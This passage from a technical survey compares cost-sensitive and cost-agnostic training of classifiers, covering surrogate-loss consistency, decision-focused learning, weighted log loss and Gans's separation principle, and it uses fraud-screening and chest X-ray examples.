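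Cortes and colleagues study class imbalance, and their theorem is a fair objection to weighting the rare class more heavily when the goal is accuracy. In one of their experiments on images from 100 classes, the most common class had 200 times as many examples as the rarest, in both the training and test data. Accuracy was 78.8% with ordinary log loss and 67.5% with a version that reweighted the classes. A bank whose weights are real costs may lose less money by using them, even if accuracy falls.

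Their own remedy uses different margins for the two labels and caps the loss at 1 for each case:

min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)/ρ)),

where ρ is ρ₊ for positive cases and ρ₋ for negative ones. This loss is consistent for the error rate whatever the two margins are, because with the cap a badly misclassified case costs 1 under either label. But it is not convex, so the training algorithm replaces it with hinge or log loss, using the same margins and no cap. By Scott's slope test, the convex version has a threshold of ρ₊/(ρ₊ + ρ₋), which is one half only if the margins are equal. The algorithm did give the highest accuracy in the image experiments, at 80.5% in the one above, but the consistency theorem for the capped loss does not explain that success.

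### When the model class is limited

The guarantees so far compare a model with the best of all possible rules, and assume that training can bring the surrogate close to its lowest value over all possible scores. A linear model may be unable to do this however much data it has. Cortes and colleagues use a newer kind of guarantee, an H-consistency bound, for a chosen model class H. Zhong's work on consistency is largely about such bounds. If R*(H) is the lowest expected cost within the class, and R_L*(H) the lowest surrogate loss, the bound has the form

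R(f) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_L(f) − R_L*(H) + M_L(H)),

where Γ is non-decreasing and concave, with Γ(0) = 0. The two extra terms are minimisability gaps. M(H) is the difference between the lowest expected cost of a single rule in the class and the cost of choosing the best member of the class separately for every input. M_L(H) is the same difference for the surrogate.

For weighted hinge loss Γ(u) = u, so the bound can be rearranged as

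R(f) − R*(H) ≤ R_L(f) − R_L*(H) + M_L(H) − M(H).

This holds for any class that can produce every possible score at each single input, as linear models can. For such a class, the bound is the ordinary regret bound written differently, because choosing the best member separately at each input is as good as choosing from all possible functions. Even perfect training within the class leaves M_L(H) − M(H) on the right-hand side, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the linear rule with the lowest weighted hinge loss is the one with the lowest expected cost.

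The two can differ in a very small problem. Suppose a bank receives two equally common kinds of payment and scores each one as a·x, where x is a single positive feature and a is the only number to be learned. The first kind has x = 1 and an expected fraud loss of $8, so a $5 check saves $3. The second has x = 10 and an expected fraud loss of $3, so a check wastes $2. The score has the same sign for both kinds, so the bank must check both or neither. Checking both costs $5 per payment, and letting both through costs an average of $5.50.

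The better rule has a positive a. But at a = 0, the slope of the weighted hinge loss is −3 × 1 for the first kind of payment and 2 × 10 for the second, an average of +8.5. The loss is convex, so its minimum is at a negative a, and training leads the bank to let everything through. Weighted log loss leads to the same mistake because its slope at zero has the same sign, though it is half as large. The second kind of payment has too much influence because its feature value is ten times as large, even though less money is at stake.

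### Predicting the cost of each choice

A bank can use regression to predict the cost of each choice and then take the cheapest, instead of learning the decision directly. In the three-way fraud example, the expected costs were $110 for doing nothing, $89.60 for replacing the card and $40 for freezing the account. If a model predicts $90, $70 and $50, all three predictions are wrong, but the bank still makes the right choice because freezing the account has the lowest predicted cost.

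To see how prediction errors affect decisions, let C(x, a) be the true expected cost of choice a and g(x, a) the predicted one. Suppose the model picks a when b is best. Since g(x, a) can't be greater than g(x, b),

C(x, a) − C(x, b) ≤ [C(x, a) − g(x, a)] + [g(x, b) − C(x, b)].

The regret is thus at most the combined error on the two choices. For the classifier to replace the card when freezing the account is best, those errors would have to add up to at least $49.60.

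Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the loss used to fit the predictions affects how quickly the regret falls. They scale all costs to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the learner sees the cost of every choice for each of n training cases. The learner picks from a finite set F of cost functions that contains the true one. If there are k choices and the guarantee may fail with probability δ, let

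D = k·ln(k·|F|/δ),

where |F| is the number of functions in the set. D measures how much there is to learn. Let V* be the average cost of the best possible rule. Apart from constant factors, the regret is at most

√(D/n) with squared error,

√(V*·D/n) + D/n with log loss.

Log loss here means −y·ln g − (1 − y)·ln(1 − g), where y is the observed cost. It is usually applied to labels of 0 and 1, but its average is also lowest when g equals the true mean of y if y takes fractional values such as 0.3.

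With squared error, quadrupling the data halves the bound. If V* is close to zero, the first term for log loss nearly vanishes and quadrupling the data divides the bound by about four. Suppose the largest possible cost is $10,000, the bank has 200,000 training cases and D is 20, which corresponds to two choices, about 1,100 candidate functions and a 10% chance of failure. Setting the constant factors to 1, the bounds per payment are:

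| Average cost of the best rule | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $100 | $51 |
| $100 | $100 | $11 |
| $1 | $100 | $2 |

The real constants are larger, so only the comparison is meaningful. The last row resembles fraud screening, where the largest possible loss is enormous but the best rule loses little on a typical payment.

Log loss has the advantage because it gives more weight to errors in predicting small costs. A quantity between 0 and 1 can't vary much if its average is near 0, so a small expected cost can be estimated precisely. Squared error penalises a prediction of 0.02 when the truth is 0.01 as much as a prediction of 0.51 when the truth is 0.50, whereas the excess log loss is about 16 times larger for the first error. With squared error, random variation in the high-cost cases can therefore dominate the fit and spoil the predictions for the low-cost ones.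 Wang and colleagues credit Dylan Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy with discovering this benefit of log loss.

The mathematics behind it is an inequality for the means of two distributions P and Q on the interval from 0 to 1:

|mean of P − mean of Q| ≤ 6·σ(P)·d + 8·d².

Here σ(P) is the standard deviation of P, and d is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. With suitable training, d² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The first term then shrinks like σ(P)/√n and the second like 1/n, so a lower variance makes the slower term smaller. V* appears in the bound because the analysis of log loss treats a cost as if it were the probability of a yes-or-no event, whose variance is at most its mean.

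A learner can exploit the actual variance by predicting the whole distribution of each cost. It fits these distributions by maximum likelihood, which means that it chooses the ones under which the observed costs are most probable. If P is now the set of candidate distributions and D′ = k·ln(k·|P|/δ), the bound becomes

√((σ̂² + σ*²)·D′/n) + D′/n,

where σ̂² and σ*² are the average variances of the costs incurred by the learned rule and the best rule. This bound shrinks like 1/n when those variances are close to zero, even if the costs themselves are high. For example, the best choice might always cost about half the maximum. V* would then be about 0.5, and the log-loss bound would shrink only like 1/√n. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that the differences in speed are real and not a result of loose analysis.

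The drawbacks of fitting distributions are that the candidates must include the true distribution of every cost, a stronger requirement than including its true average, and that D′ may be much larger than D. All three guarantees also require training data that includes the cost of every choice. A lender lacks this data for applicants it refused, because it never learns what their loans would have earned or lost.

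## The case for putting costs into training

The argument for cost-sensitive training starts from the fact that no model estimates every probability correctly. A model from a restricted class, such as linear rules, can often reduce its errors on some cases only by making larger errors on others. If the training loss ignores costs, the model may make its larger errors on the cases where mistakes are costly.

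Suppose a bank receives three equally common kinds of $1,000 payment, labelled x = 0, 1 and 2, and estimates the risk of fraud with a straight line in x. The first line below has the smallest squared error. The threshold is a 0.5% risk of fraud.

| x | True risk | Best-fitting line | Another line | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −6.5% | −1% | Let through |
| 1 | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0% | Let through |
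| 2 | 40% | 33.4% | 1% | Check |

With the best-fitting line, the bank checks the middle kind of payment and wastes $3 each time, because a $5 check prevents an expected loss of only $2. The other line is wrong by 39 percentage points on the riskiest payments, but this costs the bank nothing because estimates of 1% and 40% both lead to a check.

A supporter of cost-agnostic training can reply that the bank should change its cutoff rather than the training loss. The best-fitting line puts the three kinds of payment in the right order, so the bank makes every decision correctly if it checks only payments with an estimate above 20%.

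### A boundary with the wrong slope

Finocchiaro and colleagues construct a problem that no cutoff can repair. Positive and negative cases are equally common, and each case has two features. The feature x₂ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Given x₂, the feature x₁ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation x₂, centred on x₂ for positive cases and on −x₂ for negative ones. The logarithm of the odds that a case is positive is then

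[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / (2x₂²) = 2x₁/x₂,

so p(x) = σ(2x₁/x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If a false positive costs 0.2 and a false negative costs 0.8, the decision threshold is 0.2. The probability exceeds it when 2x₁/x₂ is above ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which means that x₁ + 0.69x₂ is above zero. For a false-positive cost of α and a false-negative cost of 1 − α, the best boundary is

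x₁ + ½·ln((1 − α)/α)·x₂ = 0.

This is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs. (The last line of the published proof omits the ½, which the main text includes.) When the costs are equal, the boundary is x₁ = 0, a vertical line if x₁ is on the horizontal axis.

A linear model trained with log loss estimates p(x) as σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). It can't match the true probabilities, which depend on the ratio 2x₁/x₂. The distribution stays the same if we swap the labels and reverse the sign of x₁, so a positive w₂ fits as well as a negative one of the same size, and the best value is zero. The model's score therefore depends only on x₁, and every cutoff produces a vertical boundary.

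Suppose two cases both have x₁ = −0.3. The one with x₂ = 1 has a 35% chance of being positive, and its best label is +1. The one with x₂ = 0.1 has only a 0.2% chance, and its best label is −1. The model gives both cases the same score. Changing the cutoff moves the vertical line left or right but doesn't tilt it.

Labelling cases by the sign of x₁ has an expected cost of 0.079. The best vertical line, near x₁ = −0.24, reduces this to 0.066, and the tilted line reduces it to 0.056. Moving the cutoff alone therefore removes a little over half of the avoidable cost.

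Finocchiaro and colleagues use this example to prove that when the two kinds of mistake have different costs, minimising a proper loss over linear models does not always give the lowest expected cost, even if some linear rule makes the best possible decision for every input. This holds for any fixed cutoff and any proper loss that treats the two labels symmetrically, such as log loss or squared error. One counterexample is enough for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

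A more flexible model avoids the problem in this example. If an engineer adds the ratio x₁/x₂ as a third feature, logistic regression can represent p(x) exactly, and the user can then apply any threshold. But someone has to think of this feature or use a model that can learn it from the data.

### Losses that can find the right slope

A second theorem by Finocchiaro and colleagues gives a positive result for embedding losses, which are convex and piecewise linear. An embedding loss represents each decision by a point where the loss equals the cost of that decision under each true label. The average loss is lowest at the point for the best decision. Weighted hinge loss is an example with two labels. At scores of +1 and −1, it equals twice the cost of the corresponding decision, and the factor of two does not change which decision is best.

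The theorem states that minimising an embedding loss within a model class also minimises the expected cost within that class, under two main assumptions:

- Some model in the class leads to the best possible decision for every input.
- The class contains models whose outputs come arbitrarily close to the points that represent the decisions.

Linear models meet the second assumption if a function such as 2σ(z) − 1 squeezes their scores into the range from −1 to +1, because larger weights push the outputs towards the ends of that range. But this makes training harder, because the hinge loss of the squeezed score is 2σ(−yz), an S-shaped curve that is not convex in the weights. The theorem describes the minimum but does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find it.

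Finocchiaro and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to check, because it depends on where the unknown p(x) crosses the threshold. The assumption failed in the earlier example of a bank with a score of a·x, where weighted hinge loss led to the worse of the two available rules.

This assumption is harder to satisfy when costs depend on the case. The theorem uses one cost matrix for all cases. If α varied between cases in the example above, each case would have a boundary with its own slope, and a single linear rule in x₁ and x₂ usually could not make every decision correctly.

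Weighting log loss by the costs can also fail, even when a linear rule makes all the best decisions. Finocchiaro and colleagues show this with four possible inputs and p(x) = σ(x₁/x₂). A false positive costs 0.3 and a false negative costs 0.7, so the threshold for predicting +1 is 30%. The rule "+1 if x₁ + x₂ is positive" makes the best decision for all four inputs. Minimizing weighted log loss gives x₁ and x₂ weights of about 0.68 and 0.20, which label the input (−1, 3) as −1 even though its probability of being positive is 42%, above the threshold. That input accounts for 5% of cases, and the mistake raises the expected cost by about 6%.

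### Experiments with small models

Finocchiaro and colleagues tested these losses on artificial data from their example and on three real data sets. One was the German credit data. The others were records of students who dropped out, stayed enrolled or graduated, and health data on people with no diabetes, pre-diabetes or diabetes. With all the available data, the average costs on test cases were:

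| Task | Model | Log loss | Log loss with tuning | Weighted log loss | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Linear | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| Artificial | Network | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| Credit | Linear | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Credit | Network | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Students | Linear | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| Students | Network | 0.622 | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
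| Diabetes | Linear | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes | Network | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

The results on artificial data agree well with the theory. The published costs are 5/6 and 1/6, but the results only make sense with costs of 5 and 1, for which the lowest possible average cost is 0.300. The linear model with the embedding loss came very close to that minimum. Replacing the linear model with a four-layer neural network reduced the advantage of the embedding loss over tuned log loss from 0.087 to 0.028, as we would expect if flexible models partly avoid the problem.

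On the credit data, cost-sensitive training helped the linear model, but the results are too close to tell whether it helped the network. In the main experiments, which used only 500 cases from each data set, the linear model's average cost was 0.685 with tuned log loss and 0.625 with the embedding loss. Both are modest improvements on refusing everyone, which would cost about 0.70.

On diabetes, tuned log loss was best for the linear model, while the embedding loss was best for the network. The network trained with log loss had the same cost before and after tuning, probably because it gave almost everyone the same label. If so, the comparison reflects a failure of training more than a limit of log loss itself.

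The tuning was also a weak form of post-processing. Finocchiaro and colleagues multiplied the class scores by randomly chosen weights, picked the label with the highest weighted score, and kept the weights that worked best on separate data. With three labels, this can't generally reproduce the rule of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. On 500 cases, it worsened the results on both three-label tasks. A fairer test would apply the cost matrix to the predicted probabilities, after calibrating them if necessary. None of these experiments involved context-dependent costs.

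### Fitting the decision instead of the probability

Elliott and Lieli, whose decision threshold was introduced earlier, also developed an estimation method that does allow costs to depend on context. The usual approach fits a probability function f by maximum likelihood, which here is the same as minimising log loss. Their maximum utility estimator, published in 2013, instead chooses the f whose decisions earn the highest average utility on the training cases. The decision is +1 if f(x) is above the threshold c(x) and −1 otherwise, so a straight line could replace a complicated probability curve if it were above the threshold in the same places.

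Su reports that Elliott and Lieli's method showed a large gain in utility over maximum likelihood in their simulations, especially when the model assumed the wrong form for the true probability. But Elliott and Lieli also observed that both methods tended to overfit and that theirs seemed to overfit more.

Su explains this by comparing the method to the perceptron, an early algorithm for learning linear rules. A rich enough class of functions can label every training case correctly by fitting the noise, and the costs then have no effect on the result. The method therefore needs a class rich enough to contain a good boundary but too limited to label the whole training sample perfectly.

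To find this balance, Su arranges the candidate functions in increasingly rich classes, such as polynomials of increasing degree. The method finds the best function in each class, subtracts from its utility a penalty for the class's ability to fit noise, and keeps the function with the highest result. In Su's simulations, when the assumed form of the probability was wrong, a suitable penalty gave higher utility on new cases than standard ways of selecting a maximum likelihood model. It also beat a support vector machine when the thresholds were far from one half.

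Liu and colleagues note that the estimator is also hard to compute and slow to learn. Even for linear rules, the error in the estimated coefficients shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. The simplest form of the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, is invalid for this estimator. Liu and colleagues propose replacing the objective with a surrogate that is strictly convex, which excludes hinge loss.

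### Decisions that combine many predictions

Operations researchers face the same choice when they use predictions to solve a larger problem, such as finding the fastest route through a city. Liu (2026) explains in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that more accurate predictions do not generally lead to better decisions. Decision-focused learning therefore trains the prediction model on the quality of the resulting decisions.

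Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, treat problems in which the cost of a decision is c·w. Here w is a list of quantities, such as which roads to use, and c is the list of their unknown unit costs. Let ĉ be the predicted costs, and let w*(c) be the cheapest decision when the costs are c. Their loss is

c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

the extra cost of acting on the prediction. With two possible decisions and a cost of 1 for every mistake, this is the 0-1 loss.

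They illustrate the loss with a choice between two roads, where a straight line predicts each road's travel time from one feature. The true travel times follow curves. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so they pick the slower road for a range of inputs. Lines fitted with the new loss are far from the data, but they cross where the true curves do and pick the faster road in all 20 training cases.

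Like the 0-1 loss, this loss is hard to minimise, so Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a convex upper bound called SPO+:

max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w, plus 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

When the decision loss reduces to 0-1 loss, SPO+ becomes hinge loss with the score doubled. SPO+ is provably consistent if the costs have a continuous distribution that covers all possible values and is symmetric about its mean, and if one decision is uniquely best at that mean. Least squares is also consistent when the model class is unrestricted, so the theory alone doesn't favour SPO+.

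Fraud losses are far from symmetric, and there SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision. Take a $1,000 payment with a 3% risk of fraud, and let d be the predicted extra cost of letting it through instead of checking it. The true value is $995 for a fraud and −$5 for a legitimate payment, with a mean of $25. For values of d between −2.5 and 497.5, the average SPO+ loss is

0.03·(995 − 2d) + 0.97·(5 + 2d),

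which increases with d. The loss is lowest at d = −2.5, so the bank would let the payment through. By Scott's slope test, SPO+ has a threshold of one half here whatever the payment is worth, because both parts of the loss have slopes of the same size at zero.

Elmachtoub and Grigas's simulations support the argument about restricted models. They generated costs for the 40 roads of a small grid from five features and compared several ways of predicting them. When the true relationship was nearly linear, linear models trained with SPO+ and with least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly better on noisy data. As the relationship became more curved, SPO+ began to do better than least squares. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves, did about as well as SPO+ with 5,000 training cases but much worse with 1,000. A flexible model can avoid the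 problem, but it may need more data.

Decision-focused training can also be slow, because many methods solve the routing or planning problem again at every step. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, reduce this work by weighting each training case. They first train an ordinary model, then divide the extra cost of its decision on each case by its prediction loss on that case. They use these ratios as weights in a second round of training. With other changes to the loss, this approach produced decisions of similar quality to those of existing methods in much less time.

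### Predicting the wrong quantity

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that predicting first and deciding afterwards can make decisions worse without limit, even with perfect models and unlimited data. In its example, the cost of a choice is the product of two uncertain quantities, such as the number of parcels and the delivery time for each. The usual two-stage method predicts the mean of each quantity and multiplies the means.

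Suppose the two quantities for the first option are equally likely to be 0 and 10 or 10 and 0. Their product is always 0, but each has a mean of 5, so the two-stage method estimates a cost of 25. For the second option, both quantities are always 4.9, so the cost is 24.01. The method picks the second option, although the first would have cost 0. In a plan with a fixed cost and many such choices, the ratio of the two-stage cost to the best possible cost grows without limit as the number of choices increases.

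This result gives only limited support for cost-sensitive training. The failure comes from multiplying two means when the quantities are correlated, the same mistake as multiplying a hotel guest's fraud risk by the average bill. A model that predicted the mean of the product would make the right choice without a decision-based loss. Cameron and colleagues also prove that the two-stage method is optimal when the costs are linear in the predicted quantities, or when the two factors are independent given the input. A bank that knows the payment amount A is in the linear case, because its expected fraud loss is p(x)·A.

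### When the costs change after training

Training with costs fits a model to one set of costs. In the example with the tilted boundary, the boundary x₁ + 0.69x₂ = 0 is best when a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive. If the two costs later become equal, keeping this boundary makes the expected cost about a third higher than necessary. With equal costs, the linear model trained with ordinary log loss would make the best decisions at a cutoff of one half.

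A bank can retrain its model when costs change, but this takes time and requires access to the training data. If the model's probabilities are good, the bank only has to change the thresholds.

Finocchiaro and colleagues accept that cost-agnostic training has an advantage when the costs are unknown or differ between users of the predictions. They point to research on omnipredictors, models whose predictions a wide range of decision makers can adapt to their own costs. But they add that the guarantees for these models often require very rich model classes, which may be impractical on small devices or in systems that must respond very quickly, such as advertising auctions.

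## The case for keeping costs out of training

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, refers to the freedom to apply different costs to the same probabilities as the option value of the information. Gans and others also make the stronger claim that leaving costs out of training can lead to better decisions even when the costs are known and never change.

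### Getting more from the same data

One argument for keeping costs out of training is statistical. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of fitting a model's parameters. The first fits them by maximum likelihood and then picks the best decision under the fitted model. The second picks the parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions on the training data.

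Maximum likelihood provably does better than training with the costs when the model class contains the true distribution and there is enough data, in the sense that its regret is no more likely to exceed any given level. When the class does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses, which agrees with the earlier counterexample for linear models.

If the model is correct, the regret of both methods shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. For large n, the regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates have the smallest variance possible in large samples. Fitting the decisions directly uses the data less fully. For example, a payment with a risk far above the threshold provides information about the parameters, but small changes in them don't alter the decision on that payment.

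The theorem covers smooth decisions, such as how much stock to order, including those that depend on the features of a case. It doesn't cover choosing a label, which is not a smooth decision. For problems with linear costs, including the bank's, Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that estimating first can reduce regret much faster, again if the model class contains the truth.

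### Two effects of one loss

A training loss determines both what a model should report for a case with a given risk and how much the model can reduce that loss by learning to tell cases apart. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call these two tasks choosing and learning. They argue that weights that are right for choosing can harm learning.

Suppose positive cases have weight w and negative cases have weight 1 − w. If a case has a true risk p and the model reports r, the average weighted log loss is

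−w·p·ln r − (1 − w)·(1 − p)·ln(1 − r).

Setting the slope in r to zero gives the best report:

r = w·p / [w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)].

With w = 0.99, a missed positive counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and the best reports are:

| True risk | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The decision threshold for these costs is 1%, so software with a default cutoff of 50% would now make the right decisions. But the model's outputs for risks of 10% and 50% are close together, and it gains little by distinguishing them.

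Weighting mistakes by their cost can greatly reduce how much a model's loss improves when it learns to tell cases apart. Suppose two equally large groups of cases have risks of 10% and 50%. Under ordinary log loss, a model that can't tell them apart reports 30% for everyone and has an average loss of 0.611. A model that can has a loss of 0.509, an improvement of 0.102. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a 99-to-1 ratio and average 1, the improvement is only 0.0077, about a thirteenth as much. Autor and colleagues describe this as a flattening of the incentive to learn.

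The flattening may not be a fault, since risks of 10% and 50% are both far above the 1% threshold and lead to the same decision. If the two groups instead have risks of 0.1% and 1.9%, one on each side of the threshold, the improvement is 0.0057 with the weights and 0.0050 without them. Here weighting slightly increases the improvement from a distinction that affects the decision, as supporters of cost-sensitive training would want.

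Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting makes learning more valuable at extreme probabilities, and so might work well where the early stages of learning are easy. Flattening could still do harm if a network has to learn coarse distinctions before it can learn fine ones.

The distorted reports themselves destroy no information, because the formula can be inverted:

p = (1 − w)·r / [w + (1 − 2w)·r].

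In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested this on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with w set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and for each weight they averaged the predictions of several networks. The weighted scores were far from the observed rates of pneumonia, but the inverse formula brought them close, so a hospital could still change its threshold after weighted training. If weighting makes the decisions worse, the cause must be in what the networks learned.

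### X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues compared two procedures. In weighted training, they used log loss with one label counting 99 times as much as any other. In the alternative, they trained the same kind of network with ordinary log loss, then multiplied each predicted probability by its label's weight and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, and two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 labels. In one further condition on the X-rays, they weighted every label by the inverse of its frequency. They trained each version five times and measured both the weighted log loss, where lower is better, and the utility of the final labels, which is the average weight of the correctly labelled images. The averages over the five runs were:

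| Emphasised label | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
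| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss than training on that loss in all seven conditions. In every condition except infiltration, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training.

The effect on decisions was smaller. For pneumonia, the loss fell by 7% and utility rose by about 6%, but utility did not rise for cardiomegaly or infiltration and barely rose for cats. Autor and colleagues expected a smaller difference, because an improved probability changes the utility only if it changes the label.

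These results don't support ignoring costs altogether. On pneumonia, networks trained without weights did worse than weighted training when their predictions were left unadjusted.

### Other explanations for the gap

Weighted training had a higher loss in the experiments, but they don't isolate flattening as the cause. Weighting also shrinks the effective sample size. About 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, or roughly 190 of 64,000, and giving each of these 99 times the weight of the others leaves an effective sample of about 3,500. Estimates that depend so heavily on 190 images will be noisier, regardless of any change in the incentive to learn.

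Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, which is that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that, if this were the reason, unweighted training would give better results even without the adjustment. The objection isn't convincing, because more precise probabilities still have to be combined with the costs before they lead to good decisions.

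Poor calibration could also contribute. The comparison uses the reports from weighted training as they are, so overconfidence would raise the loss even if the network had learned just as much. The earlier evidence that weighted scores convert back into accurate probabilities came from averages of many networks, which are usually better calibrated than single networks.

How Autor and colleagues chose the stopping point matters more for utility than for loss. They trained the X-ray networks for 40 passes through the data, measured them on the test images after each pass, and reported each run's best result. This makes both procedures look better than they would on new images. The choice of stopping point can't explain the ranking by loss for pneumonia, because the adjusted predictions were ahead after every pass in every run. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights fades in long training,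 but that is unlikely to be the main cause of the ranking, since the lowest losses came within the first ten passes.

Utility is less stable, and the pass with the highest utility was not always the one with the lowest loss. If pneumonia is as common in the test images as in the training images, the test set contains only about 55 cases, each counting as much as 99 others. Choosing the best of 40 noisy results could easily affect a comparison between 0.292 and 0.309. The five runs show how much the results vary with the randomness of training, but apparently not how much they vary with the choice of test X-rays.

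An earlier experiment that did use early stopping had a much smaller gap. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to separate pneumonia from everything else, used the loss on separate validation data to decide when to stop training, and averaged the predictions of 96 networks for each X-ray. They measured the loss with w = 0.99. Networks trained with that weight had a loss of 0.01370, and networks trained with a weight of 0.7 had a loss of 0.01365 after adjustment.

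That is a difference of 0.4%. Their test still rejected the hypothesis that training on a given loss gives the best results on that loss, with a p-value of 0.0014, so the effect is probably real but too small to matter much in practice. Autor and colleagues suggest that the gap grew to 7% in their study because a problem with many labels is more complex. But their study also dropped early stopping, used single networks instead of averages, and compared weighted training with unweighted training instead of with a weight of 0.7, and any of these changes could have contributed.

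The experiments with a 99-to-1 ratio also do not show whether another weight would have worked better. Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weight also depends on the amount of data, and the 2022 X-ray study suggests using weights smaller than the cost ratio. An engineer who wants to train with weights may therefore do better by tuning them on validation data and then correcting the reports for the weights used.

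### Gans's separation principle

Gans gives conditions under which cost-agnostic training is at least as good as cost-sensitive training, whatever the user's costs. He describes a model by how widely its predicted risks spread around their average. Suppose 1% of a bank's $1,000 payments are fraudulent. An uninformative model predicts a 1% risk for each payment, while a better model might correctly predict 0.1% for half of them and 1.9% for the other half.

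A wider spread of correct probabilities never harms a user who takes the best action for each prediction. With the uninformative model, the bank checks every payment at a cost of $5. With the better model, it lets half through at an expected cost of $1 each and checks the rest, for an average cost of $3. In general, the value of each action is a straight line in the predicted risk, and the value of the best action is the highest of these lines at each point. That makes it convex, and the average of a convex function can't fall when its input spreads out around the same mean.

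The remaining step is to show that putting costs into the loss narrows the spread. Let Q be the predicted risk of a randomly chosen case, and let H(p) be the lowest possible average loss on cases with risk p. Gans assumes that training minimises

E[H(Q)] + C(Q),

where C(Q) is a learning cost that represents limited data, limited model capacity and similar obstacles. The idea of such a cost comes from *Modeling Machine Learning*, whose X-ray results were consistent with one. That evidence is weak, because the study compared only three weights and the results remained consistent in only 53% of resampled data sets.

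Let H₀ belong to the loss without costs and H₁ to the loss with costs. The diminishing-value condition states that D = H₁ − H₀ is a convex function, which means that costs reduce the benefit of spreading out the predictions. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the results of training with the two losses. Each is the best choice for its own loss, so

E[H₁(Q₁)] + C(Q₁) ≤ E[H₁(Q₀)] + C(Q₀),

E[H₀(Q₀)] + C(Q₀) ≤ E[H₀(Q₁)] + C(Q₁).

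Adding these inequalities cancels the learning costs and leaves E[D(Q₁)] ≤ E[D(Q₀)]. If Q₁ were more spread out than Q₀, the convexity of D would imply the opposite inequality (Gans uses a strict form of the condition to rule out ties). So training with costs can't produce the wider spread.

Gans's conclusion that training without costs does at least as well also depends on assuming that one of the two results is always at least as spread out as the other. This assumption is substantial because one model might be better at separating low risks and the other at separating high ones, and then neither would be better for every user.

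### The scale of the weights

Whether the diminishing-value condition holds depends on more than the ratio of the costs. For log loss with weights w₊ on positive cases and w₋ on negative ones, Gans shows that it holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. The formula behind this result compares how much a model gains by making a small distinction around a risk p with and without the weights. The ratio of the two gains is

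w₊·w₋ / [w₋ + p·(w₊ − w₋)].

Three pairs of weights with the same 99-to-1 ratio give very different results:

| Weights | Ratio at 0.1% risk | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 99 and 1 | 90 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the gain is smaller at every risk than without weights, and the condition holds. The condition also holds for weights of ½ and ½, which treat all mistakes alike and halve the loss. With weights of 99 and 1, the gain is never smaller than without weights, so the same proof supports weighted training. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, the gain is larger below the 1% threshold and smaller above it, so the theorem can't be used to rank the two methods.

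Gans acknowledges that the theorem has to take the scale of the loss as given. The learning cost stays fixed when the loss changes, so multiplying the loss by 100 makes the learning cost smaller relative to the loss. Autor and colleagues point out that engineers would in practice offset such a change by adjusting the learning rate. There is therefore little reason to judge weighted training by the scale where it looks worst.

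Gans presents the theorem as an explanation for the experiments by Autor and colleagues, but their weights don't meet its condition. They set the scale so that a model reporting only the overall frequency of each label would have the same loss with and without weights. On CIFAR-10 this gives cats a weight of about 9.2 and every other label a weight of about 0.09. (The theorem is also about two labels, not ten.)

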